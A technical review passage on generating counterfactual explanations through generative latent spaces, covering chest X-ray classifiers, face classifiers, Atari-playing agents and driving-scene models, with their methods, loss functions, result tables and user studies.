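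In the published examples, the prediction changed smoothly along the line, even though the method never recomputes the gradient. The size of the code mattered more. The classifiers take images of 224 by 224 pixels, and the final autoencoder had a code of 4,608 numbers, about one for every eleven pixels. With larger codes, the shift caused spotty changes with no clear connection to the disease. With smaller codes, it changed the size of the heart, but the smallest codes lost details such as the ribs. This fits the four-pixel example, since with a code large enough to reproduce every detail, the search can change the image as freely as it could in pixel space.

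Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, then assessed 240 X-rays on which one classifier had reported a finding. The X-rays covered six kinds of finding, with 40 images each, and the classifier was wrong on half of the images according to the dataset's labels. The radiologists saw every image twice, once with three saliency maps and once with the film and a heatmap of the changes, and rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

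Radiologists' confidence was 0.15 points higher with the film when the classifier was right (p = 0.01) and 0.04 points higher when it was wrong, which is not a significant difference from zero (p = 0.57). The differences had a spread of about one point in both cases. The film didn't lower radiologists' confidence in the wrong predictions, as it would have if it had helped them catch errors. Cohen and colleagues saw a risk of overconfidence in this result, though they add that some of the labels may have been wrong.

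*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a short report on the same study, breaks the results down by finding. For masses, confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for wrong ones, as desired. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the changes were +0.23 and −0.03. These were the best of six findings, so chance may have contributed. A plausible reason for the result on masses is that the classifier sometimes mistook an implanted port for a mass, and the video then showed the port shrinking, which made the mistake obvious. One radiologist also came to suspect that the classifier sometimes reported air around the lung just because the patient had a chest tube.

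### DiVE and trivial counterfactuals

The easiest way to change a smile classifier's output is usually to add or remove a smile. In *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) call such a counterfactual trivial because it doesn't help a developer understand why the classifier makes mistakes. Their method, DiVE, searches for several counterfactuals at once and is designed to make each one change something different.

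It depends on a disentangled latent space, in which each latent number ideally controls one property of the image, such as hair colour. Rodríguez's team used a variational autoencoder with 128 latent numbers and a training loss that discourages statistical dependence between them. The search then adjusts *n* changes to the code, *ε*₁ to *ε*ₙ, to minimise

Σ output loss(*ε*ᵢ) + *λ* Σ (‖*x* − *G*(*z* + *ε*ᵢ)‖₁ + *γ*‖*ε*ᵢ‖₁) + *α* · similarity(*ε*₁, …, *ε*ₙ).

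The term with *γ* is a Manhattan distance in the code, which favours changing few latent numbers. The similarity term squares the cosine of the angle between each pair of changes, sums the squares and takes the square root. The squared cosine is 1 for changes in the same or opposite directions, 0.5 at 45 degrees and 0 at right angles, so adding a beard and removing one don't count as different explanations.

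Several latent numbers may affect a smile, so all *n* counterfactuals can still be trivial. A stricter version therefore measures each latent number's influence on the classifier by the average squared derivative of the log-probability (the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix). It then stops the search from changing the most influential numbers. The last version uses the whole matrix to group latent numbers that act together and confines each counterfactual to one group.

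The team used a second face-recognition network as an "oracle" to count successes. A counterfactual is non-trivial if the classifier's prediction changes but the oracle still predicts the original class. The table gives the results for a classifier that predicts whether a face is young. Progressive Exaggeration is an earlier GAN-based method by Singla and colleagues.

| Method | Non-trivial counterfactuals | Attributes changed, on average |
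|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 5.1% | 3.74 |
| xGEMs search with DiVE's network design | 18.6% | 6.92 |
| The same, with a disentangled code | 34.6% | 6.70 |
| DiVE | 43.5% | 4.81 |
| DiVE, restricting influential numbers | 43.0% | 4.82 |
| DiVE, one group per counterfactual | 51.1% | 4.58 |

The disentangled code alone almost doubled the success of the older search. Restricting the influential numbers made no difference here, and grouping them added about eight points. In a wider test on CelebA, restricting them helped on average.

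By the usual definition, every success in this table is an adversarial example, though one with a visible change, such as different hair. These examples help a developer looking for shortcuts, but someone who wants to know whether a smile classifier uses the mouth at all needs the trivial counterfactual. Preventing the search from using the most influential features also keeps it from showing which features affect the classifier's output most.

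DiVE found planted shortcuts but underestimated them. The team trained a smile classifier on faces in which only the men smiled. When the search made faces "smiling", the apparent gender changed in 22 per cent of cases, compared with the team's estimate of 75 per cent for the classifier's true bias. When it made faces "not smiling", the figures were 36 and 67 per cent. The two rival methods did no better overall, with figures between 12 and 35 per cent.

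A further test used Synbols, a generator of small black-and-white images of letters in many fonts. Rodríguez and colleagues tied certain fonts to certain letters, trained the autoencoder on one part of the alphabet and used it to explain a classifier on another. DiVE still found non-trivial counterfactuals, and the versions that used the Fisher matrix again did best. So the decoder needn't have seen the same classes as the classifier, at least when the classes share the same kinds of strokes. DiVE was still in use in 2026, when *XposedMIA*, a paper on privacy attacks that exploit explanations, included it among its visual counterfactual methods.

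### Features that the decoder cannot draw

In the four-pixel example, the model responded most strongly to the contrast between pixels 3 and 4, but the latent search could not change that contrast because the decoder always brightens the two pixels together. The contrast therefore adds nothing to the latent gradient. This is the intended result if the contrast is noise, but if it is a shortcut, such as the edge of the copyright tag in the horse photograph, the search misses the main reason for the model's decision.

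The result shows no sign of this. The search can still change the classifier's output in another way, probably by altering the horse, and the counterfactual then makes it look as though the classifier relies on horses.

An autoencoder that minimises average pixel error is especially likely to lose small details, because reproducing them barely reduces that error. Small objects in game frames often vanish. Cohen and colleagues warn that their method can't represent a feature the decoder can't express. They tuned the autoencoder for the findings they studied and expect it to do worse on others. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, note that autoencoders tend to lose detail on complex data, and chose pretrained GANs.

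A sharper generator doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Explaining in Style* (2021) points out that a GAN trained on a set of images may not capture the structures that a particular classifier uses, in which case no search can find them. Its method, StylEx, therefore includes the classifier in the GAN's training. The generator receives the classifier's intended output as an extra input, and a loss term penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs for an image and for its reconstruction. StylEx then searches for counterfactuals along the generator's learned "style" directions, which control features of the image.

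This makes the generator more likely to draw a copyright tag if the classifier relies on one. But each classifier then needs its own generator. Cohen's team wanted to avoid that, because a fixed autoencoder works with any existing classifier and allows a fair comparison between several.

### Changes that come from reconstruction

The search starts from the autoencoder's reconstruction of the query, which the classifier may score differently from the query itself. Suppose a classifier gives 0.70 for an X-ray, 0.52 for its reconstruction and 0.48 for the final counterfactual. The decision has flipped and the output has fallen by 0.22, but 0.18 of that fall came from passing the image through the autoencoder and only 0.04 from the search. Anyone comparing the X-ray with the counterfactual would attribute the whole fall to the visible change, perhaps a slightly smaller heart. If the reconstruction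 had scored 0.49, the search would have stopped before its first step and returned a slightly blurred copy of the query as the explanation.

Cohen and colleagues measured this gap for three classifiers, using 500 images for each average. Reconstruction alone lowered the output by an average of 0.12 when the X-ray had the finding and 0.04 when it didn't. The largest drop was in one classifier's average output for fluid around the lungs, which fell from 0.54 to 0.32, crossing the team's 0.5 threshold for a positive report before any search began. The larger drop on positive images suggests that the autoencoder removes some of the features that raise the prediction, and the team interprets it the same way.

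The heatmaps avoid part of the problem by comparing the shifted images with the reconstruction instead of the original X-ray, so they show only the changes the search made. But the radiologists were judging the classifier's prediction for the original X-ray, and that prediction may have depended on something missing from every frame of the video.

Publishing the classifier's outputs for the query, the reconstruction and the final image of each counterfactual would take almost no extra work. A large gap between the first two would also be a sign of a blind spot, because it means the decoder has changed something the classifier uses. A small gap is weaker evidence that there is no blind spot, since the effects of two lost features can cancel out. StylEx penalizes this gap directly during training.

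### Plateaus and Clarity

Even with a perfect decoder, the search can reach a plateau, a region where the model's output is too flat to guide it. A two-class network typically turns a raw score into a probability *p* with the sigmoid function, whose slope is *p*(1 − *p*). The slope is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but about 0.0001 at 0.9999, roughly 2,500 times smaller.

How much harm this does depends on the loss. A search that follows the probability itself barely moves if it starts on a plateau, unless it takes longer steps, as Latent Shift can do by raising *λ*. Cross-entropy mostly avoids this problem at the start. Its slope with respect to the raw score is *p* − 1, where *p* is the probability of the target class, so the slope is close to −1 when *p* is near zero. But once *p* passes 0.99, the slope is smaller than 0.01 in size, and the search does little to improve the image further.

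In *Clarity*, Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022) found this kind of early stop on MNIST. REVISE reached a target probability of 0.99, but some of its digits were ambiguous, and one 5 that was supposed to become a 1 turned into an arbitrary symbol. They trace this to the region between the classes. Hardly any training images lie between the 5s and the 1s, so a classifier can put its boundary almost anywhere in the gap, and cross-entropy training encourages the predicted probability to rise from 0 to 1 as steeply as possible. A variational autoencoder then gives most of its latent space to images like those in its training data and squeezes the gap into a thin layer, which makes the rise even steeper in the latent space. A search can therefore cross the gap and reach a target probability near 1 before the image looks like a 1.

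To test this account, the team moved in a straight line from the code of one digit to the code of another and plotted the target probability along the way. They did this for 50 classifiers trained on images and 50 trained on latent codes. The image classifiers produced steep curves, some with several peaks where a search could get stuck. The curves for the latent classifiers varied, but they were smooth and rose steadily.

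Clarity builds on this result. It trains an ensemble of classifiers directly on latent codes and minimises

(1/*M*) Σ ℓ(*C*ₘ(*z′*), *y′*) + *λ* *d*(*z*, *z′*),

where *C*₁ to *C*_M_ are the classifiers and *d* is a distance between codes. Averaging over the ensemble reduces the effect of each classifier's peculiarities. The decoder draws only the final image, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through it, and the search runs up to ten times faster. The ensemble isn't enough by itself: when the team gave REVISE 50 image classifiers, its digits improved only marginally. In one attempt to turn a 3 into an 8, that version spent more than 200 steps at a local optimum and still returned an unrealistic image.

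Clarity's published digit images are more convincing than those of its rivals. On CelebA, where the task was to change only hair colour, REVISE sometimes changed the person's gender or added makeup, while Clarity could stay closer to the original. But the 2022 paper describes the two methods as similar overall on faces and calls those results preliminary. The team compared the pictures by eye, so the comparison is better evidence for the explanation of plateaus than for how often Clarity succeeds.

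The latent classifiers labelled 96 per cent of test digits correctly, compared with 99 per cent for classifiers trained on images, so they made four times as many errors. In a shorter version of the paper that Theobald and colleagues presented at the ESANN conference in 2024, the figures were 98 and 99 per cent.

### Explaining a classifier trained on codes

Clarity can't explain a classifier already trained on images. Theobald and colleagues acknowledge this, and present Clarity as a classifier that is explainable by design, not as a tool for debugging other models. The hospital with an ordinary network has the same difficulty here as with a robust classifier, because the counterfactuals explain a different model from the one it uses. A model that gets 99 per cent of images right and one that gets 96 per cent right must disagree on at least 3 per cent of them. Even where they agree, they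 may do so for different reasons. A latent classifier can't use a copyright tag that the encoder has discarded, so its counterfactuals would never reveal that an image classifier depends on the tag.

If the hospital uses Clarity's own classifier, the objection mostly disappears. The deployed model is then the encoder followed by the latent classifiers, so any feature the encoder drops can't affect its decisions. The remaining problem is that the search checks the output for the code *z′*, while the doctor sees the image *G*(*z′*). Encoding that image may give a slightly different code, which may lead to a different decision. The counterfactual is valid for the deployed model only if the model also gives the wanted output for *G*(*z′*).

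The latent classifiers could also serve as surrogates for the original image classifier, supplying smooth gradients. Theobald's team trained theirs to predict the correct labels, but one could train them to imitate the original model's outputs instead. One would then have to check that the decoded image flips the original model's prediction, and again subtract the reconstruction gap from the result.

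## Changing an agent's choice of action in game frames and street scenes, from 2019

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does next. In an Atari game, the policy is usually a neural network that takes frames from the screen and gives a probability for each joystick action. Researchers train it by reinforcement learning, in which the network plays the game and the actions that led to higher rewards become more likely. The trained network works much like a classifier, with actions in place of classes, so a counterfactual is a slightly different frame for which the agent would choose another action. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Pacman. An agent takes a detour to a pill, perhaps because of a ghost or because it hasn't learned the shorter path. If it takes the short path in a frame without the ghost, the ghost was probably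 the reason.

Agents are harder to explain than image classifiers in some ways. Huber and colleagues note that an agent has no labelled training set to build on, and that its actions may look odd to a person but be part of a good long-term strategy. A single changed frame explains only one of the thousands of choices in a game, and the objects that determine that choice can be tiny.

### Searching the agent's internal code

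Olson, Neal and colleagues adapted the latent search to game-playing agents in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019), and published a fuller version in 2021. Each agent takes the four most recent frames, each shrunk to 80 by 80 grey pixels, and reduces them to an internal code of 256 numbers, which a final layer turns into action probabilities. This code is a natural place to search because everything that affects the agent's choice passes through it.

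An agent has no decoder to turn the 256 numbers of its internal code back into a frame. The simplest remedy is to train a generator to draw the frame from the code, then adjust the code by gradient descent until another action becomes the most likely. When Olson and colleagues tried this, the generator reproduced real frames accurately, but its counterfactual frames were unrealistic. Most combinations of 256 numbers never occur in play, so gradient descent soon reaches codes the generator was never trained on.

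They therefore trained a second network, a Wasserstein autoencoder, on the internal codes. It compresses each code from 256 numbers to 128 and then expands it back to 256. A penalty during training keeps the compressed codes in a compact distribution with few gaps. As a check, they had the agent choose its actions from the expanded codes alone, and its average score stayed the same.

Write *w* for the compressed code, *w*₀ for its value at the query, and *p*(*w*) for the probability of the wanted action. The search then minimises

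‖*w* − *w*₀‖² + log(1 − *p*(*w*))

by gradient descent on *w*. The first term keeps the code close to the query's. The second is near zero when the wanted action is very unlikely, and falls without limit as its probability approaches 1.

Unlike cross-entropy, this second term is weak when the wanted action is improbable. Its slope with respect to the raw score of that action is −*p*, so at a probability of 0.01 it pushes toward the action with only a hundredth of its full strength. The distance term starts to counteract this push as soon as the code moves, so the search can settle almost where it began. Olson and colleagues report that many target actions led to no change in the image. The small initial slope may be part of the reason, but nobody has tested this.

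### Why the encoder has to hide the action

Another pair of networks, an encoder and a generator, draws the frame. The encoder reduces the current frame to 16 numbers, and the generator redraws the frame from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities. To make a counterfactual, the team keeps the 16 numbers and replaces the action probabilities with those the search found.

With ordinary training, this replacement has no effect on the picture, because the 16 numbers already contain enough to reproduce the frame and the generator does not need the action probabilities. Olson's team solved this by adding a discriminator, a network that tries to predict the action probabilities from the 16 numbers. They trained the encoder to produce numbers from which the discriminator can only guess that all actions are equally likely. Suppose an agent moves left whenever its ship is to the right of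 an enemy. The encoder then has to leave out the ship's position relative to the enemy, and the generator can recover it only from the action probabilities. Changing those probabilities therefore moves the ship or the enemy.

A weight *λ* sets how strongly the encoder must hide the action. A low *λ* produces counterfactuals that barely differ from the query, while a high one makes the encoder discard too much and distorts the frames. The team used 50 for most agents but found that a fairly wide range of values gave good images.

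The published examples are easy to understand. In *Space Invaders*, where the player's ship shoots at rows of descending aliens, removing one alien changes the agent's action from "move left and shoot" to "move right". In *Q\*bert*, where a character hops around a pyramid and colours its squares, the agent would go up and left if it had already coloured the square to its upper right. In *Seaquest*, where the agent controls a submarine, it would turn round and fire if a new enemy appeared on its left.

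However, the generated frame reflects very little of what the search finds. The search ends at a point described by 128 numbers, but the generator receives only the resulting action probabilities, which for *Space Invaders* are six numbers. Two searches that end at very different points with the same probabilities therefore produce exactly the same frame. The frame shows what the game tends to look like when the agent has those probabilities and the 16 hidden-action numbers stay fixed, but it may not show what the search changed in the agent's internal code.

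One of the team's tests suggests that the gradient search matters less than the generator. They skipped the search and set the wanted action's probability to 1.01 times that of the original action, then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 1. The resulting frames were as good as those from the full method, with a small but meaningful change. The team kept the search because the agent may never produce probabilities like those set by hand.

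### Losing the bullet

In a frame of 80 by 80 pixels, a bullet of 2 by 2 pixels covers 0.0625 per cent of the image. A decoder that leaves out only the bullet still reproduces more than 99.9 per cent of the pixels correctly, even though the bullet may be the only reason for the agent's next move.

With a squared-error loss, the gradient at each pixel is twice that pixel's error. If the decoder omits a white bullet on a black background, the gradients at the bullet's four pixels add up to 8. If all the other pixels are wrong by two of the 255 brightness steps, which nobody would notice, their gradients add up to about 100. Training therefore mostly improves the background.

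Olson and colleagues addressed this with loss clipping, replacing each pixel's loss with max(loss, 0.0001), so that a pixel already within about two brightness steps of the right value has a gradient of zero. In the example, this removes the background's 100 and leaves the bullet's 8. The generator works on full-size colour frames rather than the agent's shrunken ones, but a bullet takes up about as small a share of them. The team describes clipping as critical for keeping small objects like the bullet.

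Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, addressed the same problem by multiplying each pixel's reconstruction error by a saliency weight, so that errors count more where the agent's output is sensitive. They also penalised any difference between the agent's outputs for a frame and for its reconstruction. To test this, they let agents play while receiving only reconstructed frames. The table gives average scores over 20 runs.

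| Frames the agent received | *Pong* | *Atlantis* | *Q\*bert* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Reconstructed by a plain variational autoencoder | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Reconstructed with saliency weights only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Reconstructed with saliency weights and output penalty | 14 | 109 | 31 |

*Pong* depends on a ball of a few pixels, which the plain autoencoder mostly leaves out. The full method restores the agent's score completely. In *Q\*bert*, the agent still loses more than half its score with the full method, so the reconstructed frames must lack something it needs. Measuring the agent's score on reconstructed frames is a stricter test than looking at them, and anyone who plans to explain an agent through a decoder could run it first.

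Even with clipping, some of the frames Olson's team generated were blurry, and shots in *Space Invaders* still vanished occasionally. One *Seaquest* counterfactual shows two submarines, although the game only ever has one and no training frame had two. The 16 numbers probably still indicated the old position while the new action probabilities indicated another. In such a case, training on squared error can lead a generator to draw the submarine in both places, which avoids the full penalty for leaving it out of the right one.

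### Realism and finding a flawed agent

The team argued that no automatic score could replace human judgement. An agent can give the wanted action a high probability for an obviously fake frame, or for one with invisible noise. So they ran two user studies on *Space Invaders* with people who weren't experts in machine learning.

In the first, 30 people played the game for five minutes and then rated 30 images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Ten images came from the game, ten from the full method and ten from the simple generator that draws frames directly from the internal code. The average rating was 4.97 for real frames, 4.00 for the counterfactuals and 1.93 for the simple generator's images. The counterfactuals were therefore rated much closer to real frames than to the simple generator's images. The difference between the counterfactuals and real frames wasn't statistically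 significant (p = 0.458), but it was almost a full point on a six-point scale, so the result doesn't show that they looked equally real.

In the 2019 paper, the team also asked these people to rate their own understanding of the agent before and after seeing ten counterfactuals. The ratings rose for 15 people, fell for 8 and stayed the same for 7 (p = 0.098). Self-ratings are weak evidence, and the team replaced them with an objective task in the second study.

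That task was to find which of two agents had a flaw. One agent was normal. For the other, the team had masked the part of the screen with the player's ship, so it never received its own position. Other flaws the team tried were unsuitable. An agent that received only half the screen stayed in that half, and one without access to the bullets spent most of its time hiding under the barriers, so people spotted both easily. Hiding the barriers made no difference, because the agent learned where they were. The two agents in the study had almost equal scores, and people couldn't tell them apart reliably by watching them play.

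Sixty people watched a video of each agent and guessed which one was flawed. They then went through ten query frames for each agent, each shown with a changed frame and a coloured overlay of the differences, and ticked the objects the agent seemed to respond to. After seeing a chart of their own answers, they guessed again. Half saw counterfactuals from the generator, and the other half saw nearest unlike neighbours, which were real frames from 25 million steps of play in which the agent's internal code was close to the query's but the agent chose a different action.

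| | Correct before | Correct after | Named the exact flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated counterfactuals (30 people) | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Nearest unlike neighbours (30 people) | 63% | 47% | 17% |

The improvement with counterfactuals is large and statistically significant. The fall with nearest neighbours isn't significant (p = 0.14), so it's safer to conclude that they didn't help than that they did harm. One passage of the 2021 paper states that nearest neighbours also helped significantly, but this contradicts the paper's table. Nobody in either group had named the exact flaw from the videos. With nearest neighbours, 17 per cent did, close to the 12.5 per cent the team expected from guessing.

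The nearest neighbours were realistic, so realism can't explain the difference. The 25 million recorded frames often included none close to the query, so the neighbour might have many more aliens or come from a new round. People then had to look at dozens of changes, most of them unrelated to the action. For the flawed agent, the neighbours often showed the ship in a new place, which hid the flaw, while the generated counterfactuals never moved the ship.

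That last detail also limits what the study can show, because a participant could succeed by noticing that one object never moved in ten pairs of frames, without understanding anything else about the agent. The study tested only one flaw in one game. The flaw was that an object was completely missing from the agent's input, which suits a method that leaves irrelevant objects unchanged. A subtler flaw, such as responding to bullets too late, might not be visible in the explanations. The team also raised *λ* to 100 for the flawed agent to make the changes more visible, and the two groups' explanations used different rules for choosing the new action. Several participants said the chart of their own answers had influenced them most.

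### Whether the agent would take the new action

Olson's method never passes the finished frame back to the agent, so a counterfactual may look right but not change the action. Huber and colleagues measured how often this happens. Olson was a co-author, so they are unlikely to have tested the older method unfairly.

Their own method, GANterfactual-RL, uses image translation, like turning photographs of horses into zebras, instead of a gradient search. They sort recorded frames by the action the agent chose, and train a generator to turn a frame from one group into one that belongs in another. A discriminator checks whether the result looks real and predicts which action the agent would choose. The generator also translates the result back to its original group, and a loss penalizes differences from the original frame, which discourages unnecessary changes. After training, producing a counterfactual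 takes one pass through the generator, about a hundredth of a second.

The discriminator's prediction serves as a surrogate for the agent's choice of action. The generator learns to change that prediction without receiving a gradient from the agent. The method can therefore be used on any agent whose actions can be recorded, but the changed frames must be run through the real agent to check whether it chooses the wanted action. The table gives the flip rates, the share of frames for which it did.

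| Agent | Olson and colleagues | Huber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacman*, ordinary rewards | 28% | 59% |
| *Pacman*, rewarded only for power pills | 20% | 49% |
| *Pacman*, rewarded for avoiding ghosts | 20% | 46% |
| *Space Invaders*, normal | 18% | 70% |
| *Space Invaders*, flawed | 17% | 53% |

The *Pacman* agents have five actions and the *Space Invaders* agents six. If an agent chose all its actions equally often, an unrelated frame would produce the wanted action 20 per cent of the time in *Pacman* and 17 per cent in *Space Invaders*. Most of the older method's results are no better than that. The agents need four consecutive frames but the generators produce only one, so Huber's team repeated each counterfactual four times. The lack of motion may have lowered the flip rates of both methods.

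The low flip rates make the result of the 2021 study harder to interpret. People used the counterfactuals to find the flawed agent, although that agent would have taken the desired action for only about one frame in six. Huber and colleagues explain this by saying that the older method is good at separating the parts of a frame that are related to the action from the rest. Objects that don't influence the action don't move, which is enough to reveal an object that the agent doesn't receive as input, but not to show how far or in which direction an object has to move before the agent changes its action.

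Huber's team prepared the training frames by removing duplicates, balancing the number of frames for each action and dropping frames with random exploratory moves. Without these steps, the flip rate for the ordinary *Pacman* agent fell from 59 to 45 per cent.

They then tested whether counterfactuals help people understand strategies, using the three *Pacman* agents. Participants saw five typical frames for each agent and chose the objects that mattered most to it, for up to three points in all. The average score was 0.80 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL. The new method's advantage over each of the others was statistically significant. However, the team excluded people who never looked at a counterfactual, and this rule couldn't apply to the control group, which had none to look at. Of the 30 people recruited for each group, the control group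 kept all 30 but the GANterfactual-RL group kept only 23, who may have been more diligent than average.

Better understanding didn't help people choose the right agent for a task. They had to decide which agent would score more points and which would survive longer, and the three groups did about equally well. The team suggests that choosing correctly also takes knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can score more by eating ghosts than one that survives longer, though people often assume that longer survival means a higher score. The counterfactuals didn't make people more satisfied either. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 3.77 without counterfactuals and 3.20 with the older method, and some participants in both counterfactual groups complained about visual artefacts.

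### Searching for situations in which an agent does badly

Rupprecht and colleagues started from a random latent code of 100 numbers and searched for any game frame that met a chosen condition. The search used the same gradient descent through a decoder and an agent, but the results aren't counterfactuals because there was no query frame to change. When they searched over pixels instead, they got noise-like images far from any real game frame, even with the usual smoothing methods.

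One of their conditions is used to search for situations that are bad whatever the agent does. Many agents estimate the future reward for each action. The search lowers a weighted average of these estimates, with most weight on the highest, so that even the action the agent rates best has a low estimate. An added penalty keeps the latent code within the range for which the decoder was trained.

Their clearest discovery came from a *Seaquest* agent whose submarine has to surface for air. They searched for frames in which each action had a high estimated value. For every action, many of the results showed an almost empty oxygen meter, although "up" is the only sensible action in that situation. This suggested that the agent hadn't learned to surface when its oxygen was low. When the team watched it play, they found that it died mainly from suffocation rather than collisions. They point out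 that someone could have found the flaw in the 10,000 recorded frames used to train the decoder, but looking at a few generated ones was much easier.

They also trained an agent to drive in a simulator where pedestrians crossed only when it was safe. The frames with low estimated reward contained other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but never a person about to be hit. They concluded that the agent didn't recognise the danger to pedestrians. When they put the agent among pedestrians who crossed without looking, it ran them over.

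The conclusion was right, but the generated frames alone couldn't have established it. The decoder learned from the same simulator, in which people hardly ever stepped in front of a car, so it may have been unable to generate that scene. The scene could therefore have been missing because of the agent or the decoder, and the second simulator was needed to tell which. The method is better for finding possible flaws to test than for proving them.

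### Moving one car in a street scene

Real street scenes contain many objects, and a single latent code for the whole image mixes them together. Changing one number in the code may alter the weather, the road and several cars at once. Two methods from the research group of the car-parts company Valeo divide the code so that the search can change one part of the scene at a time.

*STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) uses a separate style code for each kind of region in an image. A segmentation network first produces a map that marks which pixels are road, sky, car, traffic light and so on. The image generator takes this map together with the style codes. The search keeps the map fixed and adjusts the style codes until the driving model's decision changes. It can turn a traffic light from red to green, for example, but it cannot move a car. A user can also limit the search to certain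 regions, to find out whether changing the traffic lights alone could change the decision.

Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023) designed *OCTET* to explain models trained on scenes with many objects, where earlier methods struggle. It uses a generator that builds a scene from blobs, each with its own position, size and appearance. OCTET first adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the query image, then changes them by following the gradient of the driving model's output. Because position is part of the latent code, the search can move a car as well as change its appearance.

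The pixel distance between two images is no larger when a small object moves a long way than when it moves a short way. If the object's position is a latent number, a distance between codes can make a move of 60 pixels count 30 times as much as a move of 2. The search can also shift the object gradually, instead of fading it out in one place and in at another. But the blobs first have to represent the scene accurately. If two cars share a blob, the search can't separate them, and if the blobs fail to reproduce a pedestrian, the agent may already choose a different action for the reconstruction before the search begins.

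In a small study that Valeo (2025) presented in slides, 40 people predicted a model's decisions on new images. The 20 who had seen OCTET's counterfactuals were right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the 20 who had seen none. Nobody had told them that the model's "can turn right" output depended on obstacles on both sides of the road, when only those on the right should matter. Of those who had seen counterfactuals, 65 per cent discovered this flaw, while nobody in the other group did. The flaw was subtler than the missing ship in *Space Invaders*, because people had to notice where an object mattered and not just whether it did. The study covered only one model and one flaw, and groups of 20 leave a wide margin of error.

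These street-scene models classify which manoeuvres are possible in a single photograph. They don't control a car, and their outputs don't affect which image they receive next, so the results don't apply directly to an agent that drives.

### Work on agents since 2024

Other work uses saliency to decide where to change an image. *SAFE* (2023) guides a GAN toward the parts of a street scene that most influence the driving model, and reports better validity and proximity than several earlier methods. *SAFE-RL* (2024) applies the approach to policies trained by reinforcement learning.

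*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes counterfactual research on such agents as relatively limited, and cites Olson and colleagues as the example for images. It generates alternative sequences of actions that would have led to a better outcome, rather than changed frames.

*Look Back* (2026) generates frames using a diffusion model trained on the Chrome browser's dinosaur game, where the agent can stand, jump or duck. But it changes the action and generates what the game would then have looked like, whereas Olson's team changed the frame to get a different action. It also uses these frames to train better policies, not to explain existing ones. Neither of these last two papers searches a latent space for a frame that would change an agent's choice. Newer work may do so, perhaps with a diffusion model in place of the 2021 generator,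 but it isn't easy to find.

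## Shifting an agent's value estimate and other continuous outputs, from 2022

An agent can take the same action in two game frames even though it is close to winning in one and close to losing in the other. A counterfactual that changes the action can't show this difference. To show it, the search has to change a continuous output, such as the agent's estimate of the reward still to come.

Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues built a search of this kind in *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). Their motivating example is a self-driving car on a busy street. If adding jaywalkers to the scene raises the car's estimate of how much depends on its next action, that is some evidence that the car responds to pedestrians. Few others have worked on anything similar. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counted only five methods that explain an agent's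 behaviour through changed observations of any kind.

### Value, confidence and riskiness

The team used three outcome variables, which they computed from the agent's own estimates and action probabilities:

- Value is the agent's estimate of its total future reward, with later rewards counting for less.
- Confidence is high when the agent puts nearly all its probability on one action, and low when it spreads the probability evenly.
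- Riskiness is the gap between the best and the worst result the agent expects from its possible actions, so it is large when a mistake would be costly.

Confidence and riskiness run from −1 to 1, and the team required a shift of at least 0.5. For value they required two standard deviations. Write *y*₀ for the outcome at the query, *y*₁ for the outcome at the counterfactual, *ε* for the required shift, and *s* for its direction, which is 1 for a rise and −1 for a fall. The counterfactual is valid if

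*s*(*y*₁ − *y*₀) ≥ *ε*.

(The paper prints *y*₁ − *y*₀ ≥ *sε*. That is right for a rise, but for a fall it would accept an outcome that hasn't changed at all, so it is presumably a misprint.)

### An autoencoder that also predicts outcomes

The search uses a variational autoencoder rather than using the agent directly. To train it, the team recorded 1,000 episodes of play in each game, together with the three outcome variables for every frame. Besides the usual encoder *E* and decoder *G*, the autoencoder has a separate predictor for each outcome variable, which estimates that variable from the latent code *z* alone.

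All these parts train together. The loss includes errors in both the redrawn frame and the predicted outcomes, so the encoder has to produce codes that work for redrawing and prediction. Yeh and colleagues hoped that moving through such a latent space would produce scenes that lead to different outcomes.

The result is a surrogate for the agent. The team intended it for inspectors who have only recordings and can't access the agent's network or simulator.

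### An outcome step and a plausibility step

From the query's code, the search alternates between two updates:

*z* ← *z* + *sλ*₁ ∇*z* *y*(*z*)

*z* ← *z* − *λ*₂ ∇*z* ‖*G*(*z*) − *G*(*E*(*G*(*z*)))‖

The outcome step moves the code in the direction that changes the predicted outcome fastest. The plausibility step then passes the decoded scene through the autoencoder again and moves the code to shrink the difference between the two versions. As in the Contrastive Explanation Method, a large difference suggests an unrealistic scene. If the decoded scene contains half a tank, for example, the second pass may produce a whole tank or none.

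To check this idea, the team repeatedly passed 1,000 recorded scenes and 1,000 scenes generated from random codes through the autoencoder. For both sets, a standard lower bound on the scenes' probability rose, mostly on the first pass.

They set *λ*₁ to 5 and *λ*₂ to 1. The search stops as soon as the predicted outcome has shifted far enough, or fails after 1,000 steps. It has no distance term, so only this early stop keeps the counterfactual near the query.

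Suppose the code has two numbers and the gradient of the predicted riskiness is (0.3, 0.1). The outcome step adds 5 × (0.3, 0.1), or (1.5, 0.5). If the predictor were linear, riskiness would rise by 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. That is the required shift, so the search could stop after one step.

But the code has moved √(1.5² + 0.5²), or 1.58 units. Training encourages the codes to follow a prior distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Along any line through the centre, only about 11 per cent of codes drawn from that prior lie more than 1.58 units out. If the query was already 1 unit out in the direction of the step, its new code lies farther in that direction than 99.5 per cent of them. The decoder's training may have included few such codes.

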